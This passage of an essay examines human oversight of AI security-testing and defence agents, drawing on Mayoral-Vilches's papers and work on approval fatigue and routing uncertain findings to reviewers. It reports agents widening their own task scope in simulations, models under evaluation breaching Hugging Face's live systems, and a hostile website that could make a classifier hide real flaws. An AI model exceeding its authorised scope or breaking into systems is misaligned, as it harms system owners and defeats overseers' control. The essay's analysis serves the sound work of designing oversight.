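Researchers could isolate the label's effect by giving two groups of security staff the same tool, with errors planted in its reports, and calling it "autonomous" for one group and "semi-automated" for the other. If the first group missed more of the errors, that would directly support the warning.

The harm would also depend on which people an organisation dismissed. Suppose the bus company buys an agent because the vendor calls it autonomous, and stops asking an employee to approve the reports. Its developers will waste time on false alarms, but the website will be no easier to attack. Cancelling the yearly test by human experts would be more dangerous. An agent that doesn't know how refunds should work could easily miss a flaw that lets passengers claim a refund for a ticket and still travel on it. Prins told CyberScoop in 2025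 that AI had great difficulty spotting this kind of flaw, because it has to understand what the business intended. Newer agents may be better at it, but a review like XBOW's won't catch any flaw they miss, because the reviewers only see what the tool has found.

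## Why keep a human in the loop, and does the case hold as agents improve?

In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches gave several reasons for keeping people involved in security testing. Someone has to filter out an agent's false findings, confirm complicated attacks by reproducing them, and judge how much damage a real flaw could do. Someone may also have to decide whom to tell about a serious flaw and how to repair it, which he treats as a legal and ethical matter.

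Mayoral-Vilches writes that filtering, confirming and judging impact often need "intuition and context that current AIs lack". If an agent could do this work as well as a person, that reason for employing a person would disappear. He seems to accept this, since he thinks fully autonomous attack and defence "may well be attainable in the coming years". Some of the missing context is information that people can give the agent. A bus company, for example, can tell it which database holds passengers' home addresses.

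Deciding when to disclose a flaw is harder to hand over to an agent. If an agent finds a flaw in payment software that thousands of shops use, warning the shops at once would let them protect themselves but would also alert criminals. Waiting would give the software's maker time to fix the flaw quietly. An agent might make this choice better than most people, but nobody can sue or dismiss an agent, and a shop that lost money because of the decision would want somebody to answer for it.

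This reason still holds as AI improves, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. The owner of a lift answers for its safety without approving each journey. Mayoral-Vilches appeals to "meaningful human control", a principle he takes from robotics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for it. The system has to respond to people's reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who sets an agent's limits carefully could meet both conditions, but an employee who signs reports without reading them couldn't, because she wouldn't understand what she had signed.

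### From actor to supervisor

In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, from early 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues trace how the human role has changed in the tools they helped build. People still ran the commands when using PentestGPT, but CAI runs them itself, and the paper lists human oversight as an optional component. They describe the human as moving from actor to operator, then to supervisor.

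Their newest tool adds a calculation from game theory. A program maps possible attack routes, works out the best strategy for each side, and writes advice into the agent's instructions. In 44 tests on simulated networks, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%. This guidance comes from an algorithm, so the phrase "human-guided AI" in the paper's subtitle is accurate mainly in the sense that people designed the method.

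Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still want a human supervisor, partly because they expect agents to drift without regular human input. They also keep delegated decisions out of real incident response. But they warn that human intuition "may prove insufficient to supervise" systems that reason at superhuman speed. On 54 exercises, CAI was 11 times faster than human experts overall and 938 times faster at forensics, though it was slower at cryptography.

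By July, in *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches wrote that "static, human-paced security is finished", although he still placed current defenders at Levels 3 to 4, with people supervising them. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers assess the security of their products before selling them. He argues that a certificate means little if an agent can find a new flaw the following week. He reports that the median time from disclosure to exploitation, among exploited flaws, fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He acknowledges that most of the fall came before AI agents were in general use. The figures therefore suggest that human-paced repair was already too slow before then.

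To support his case for continuous defence by agents, he reports tests of his company's Robot Immune System on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives on the humanoid without the defence and 14% with it. On the mower, it achieved 75% without the defence and 8% with it. A diagram shows the defender containing the attacks in under 8 seconds on the humanoid and under 12 on the mower. These timings are weak evidence, because the caption calls them illustrative and a table in the same paper gives the same figures as the time taken to notice the attack, not to contain it.

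Even if containment took a minute, though, nobody could read an alert, understand it and approve each step in time.

### What supervision can mean at that speed

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, based on how risky and reversible an action is, and also use monitoring and batch review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes a similar approach and sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of security action.

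The lawn mower's owner could authorize the defender in advance to block a connection or halt the mower. Both actions are easy to reverse, and a false alarm would only leave the lawn uncut. The decision is harder for the humanoid. In the timeline in *Certifying Ghosts*, the defender replaces encryption keys that the whole fleet shares, and a mistake might cut every owner off from their robot. A sensible limit would let the defender isolate one robot within seconds but make it wait for a person's approval before it touched the others.

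A stop button has limited use because the first response will be over before anyone reaches it. It helps when a mistake continues, for example if a defender keeps halting healthy mowers. Reviewing the logs afterwards can't prevent the harm, but it lets people tighten or relax the limits for next time.

Separate software has to enforce an agent's limits, because telling the model what is off limits is not enough. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers and defenders on simulated networks and recorded agents expanding the scope of their own tasks. In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, the independent researcher Joas Antonio dos Santos describes his open-source tool, NeuroSploit, which checks every action against a signed authorisation that the agent can't widen during a run.

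### What agents have done without people

Some reasons for human oversight depend on what agents can do, and contests, simulations and real attacks now provide evidence of that. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches cites the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between systems that find and repair software flaws. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, summarises two real attacks. In *CTO* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches tested a small security model on tasks that included sorting alerts.

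| Source and case | Task | Result | Human role | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches on the AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | Find flaws in 54 million lines of code | Found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 unknown real ones | Built the systems in advance | Contest |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on attack, April 2026 | Take over networks | Full control in every professional-grade scenario, but 41% of targets on a research platform | Set the starting point and objectives | Simulation without defenders |
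| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on defence, April 2026 | Protect networks from the same attacker | Attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55% | Chose where to place the defenders | Simulation |
| *BlueSTAR* on a campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025 | Spy on about 30 targets | AI did 80–90% of the work | Made decisions at four to six points | Real attack |
| *BlueSTAR* on a breach at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break into the company's live systems | Agents completed the breach in thousands of actions | None in carrying it out | Real attack by models under evaluation |
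| Mayoral-Vilches on alert sorting, October 2026 | Pick out signs of attack among 1.59 million alerts | Kept 6.0% of the groups of alerts linked to attacks | Would review about a quarter of the queue | Replay of recorded data |

The contest and the simulations are bounded domains, where the organisers chose the software or the network and an agent's mistakes did no harm outside it. Agents can clearly carry out long tasks there without step-by-step help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also cites ARTEMIS, a group of agents that outperformed nine of ten human participants on a university network with 8,000 machines. None of this shows that an agent can cope in "all conditions", as Level 5 requires, and probably no test could. But a bus company doesn't need an agent that can cope in all conditions. If an agent proved reliable on ticketing websites, the ability-based reasons for checking its work would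 no longer apply there, even if it was useless on power stations.

The difficulty with agent-run defence is reliability. On one simulated company network, a small model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading general-purpose model did. It then locked itself out and failed to replace the network's credentials. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches cites the faster detection in support of agent-run defence but doesn't mention this outcome.

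The two real attacks show that AI can operate outside a test range with little or no human help. They are weaker evidence on whether a company should leave an agent it uses unsupervised. A spy can try 30 targets, accept failure at most of them and ignore any damage, while a penetration tester must stay within agreed limits and keep the client's systems running. If anything, the Hugging Face breach supports oversight, because models under evaluation broke into a company's live systems.

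In the alert-sorting test, ranking alerts by how often they occurred kept 42.4% of the relevant groups, about seven times as many as the AI model kept. A model 200 times larger did little better, at 7.8%. However, the models saw only the type of each alert and a rough count, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with the information a human analyst has.

Dos Santos lists four requirements for Level 5 that current tools don't yet meet. An agent would have to check that repairs worked, adjust its scope as it discovered new systems, and guarantee that it wouldn't cause an outage or lose data. Regulators would also have to accept its results, which he thinks will require rules on liability. More capable models could help with the technical requirements, but the question of liability would remain.

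### How human review weakens

The main objection to keeping people in the loop is that their oversight may do little good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can properly review them. They also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

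Experience doesn't fully protect against this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People also get less practice at work they leave to a machine, so the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Bainbridge identified this "irony of automation" in 1983.

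*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about pretrial cases, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number.

These studies aren't about penetration testing, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, not an experiment. But someone who reviews an agent's findings is in much the same situation. She sees the agent's answer before forming her own, and a good agent's answer is usually right, so she gets less practice at catching mistakes as the agent improves.

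This is a problem for Mayoral-Vilches's veto rule, which keeps a system below Level 5 even if the person who could reject its results has stopped reading them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets a stricter standard, under which an operator who can't meet the conditions for oversight shouldn't count as oversight. By that standard, a tool with a compulsory approval step may still lack real supervision.

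Mitchell and colleagues would still keep people in the loop, but they want developers to build in pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, recommends quick checks for routine updates and closer ones for changes to sensitive parts such as logins and encryption. It leaves open whether developers would find ways around such a system.

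### Sending only uncertain findings to people

Dos Santos proposes a similar way to limit how much people must review in penetration testing. A separate model, which classifies findings instead of writing text, estimates how likely each one is to be real. The tool reports the findings that are probably real, discards those that probably aren't, and sends the uncertain ones to a person.

The cut-offs depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is real, *R* the cost of a human review, *F* the cost of reporting a false finding, and *M* the cost of missing a real one. Reporting the finding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and discarding it has an expected cost of *pM*. Human review is the cheapest choice when

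*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*.

Dos Santos uses $15 as an illustrative cost for a review. If a false report cost $100 and a missed flaw cost $1,500, a person should review every finding with a 1% to 85% probability of being a real flaw.

That is a much wider range than he suggests elsewhere. In one scenario, the tool discards any finding that the classifier rates more than 70% likely to deserve rejection, which he estimates would remove about 35% of them. A finding just above that threshold might have almost a 30% chance of being real. Discarding it would be cheaper than a $15 review only if missing a real flaw cost less than about $50. His formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right, which Mitchell and colleagues give good reason to doubt. But a reviewer with fewer findings might read them more carefully.

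The method also needs the probabilities to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the findings rated 80% likely to be real are real. Dos Santos hasn't measured this for penetration testing. His case study compared one run with the classifier to one without it, on a single practice website with 13 planted flaws. With the classifier, the tool found 9 flaws instead of 10 and finished about five minutes sooner. He says the comparison is too small to establish what caused the differences. No finding reached a human reviewer, so the study didn't test that part of the proposal.

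The practice website had a flaw that exposed an administrator's password. The tool rated the flaw critical without the classifier but low with it, because the agent hadn't put its evidence in the field that the classifier read. After dos Santos fixed the evidence problem, the rating returned to critical. But he acknowledges that the classifier can suppress real findings, and that a hostile website could be designed to make it do so.

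In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches tested a related approach on 72 invented findings, 12 of which needed confirmation. The model's fast mode, which classifies without writing text, flagged 7 of the 12. He says the model could be used to send low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, but in this test the other five would not have been sent for review.

Dos Santos suggests that a person should also review any finding that the agent reported with high confidence but the classifier rejected. Reviewers would then see some of the cases where the classifier was confidently wrong.
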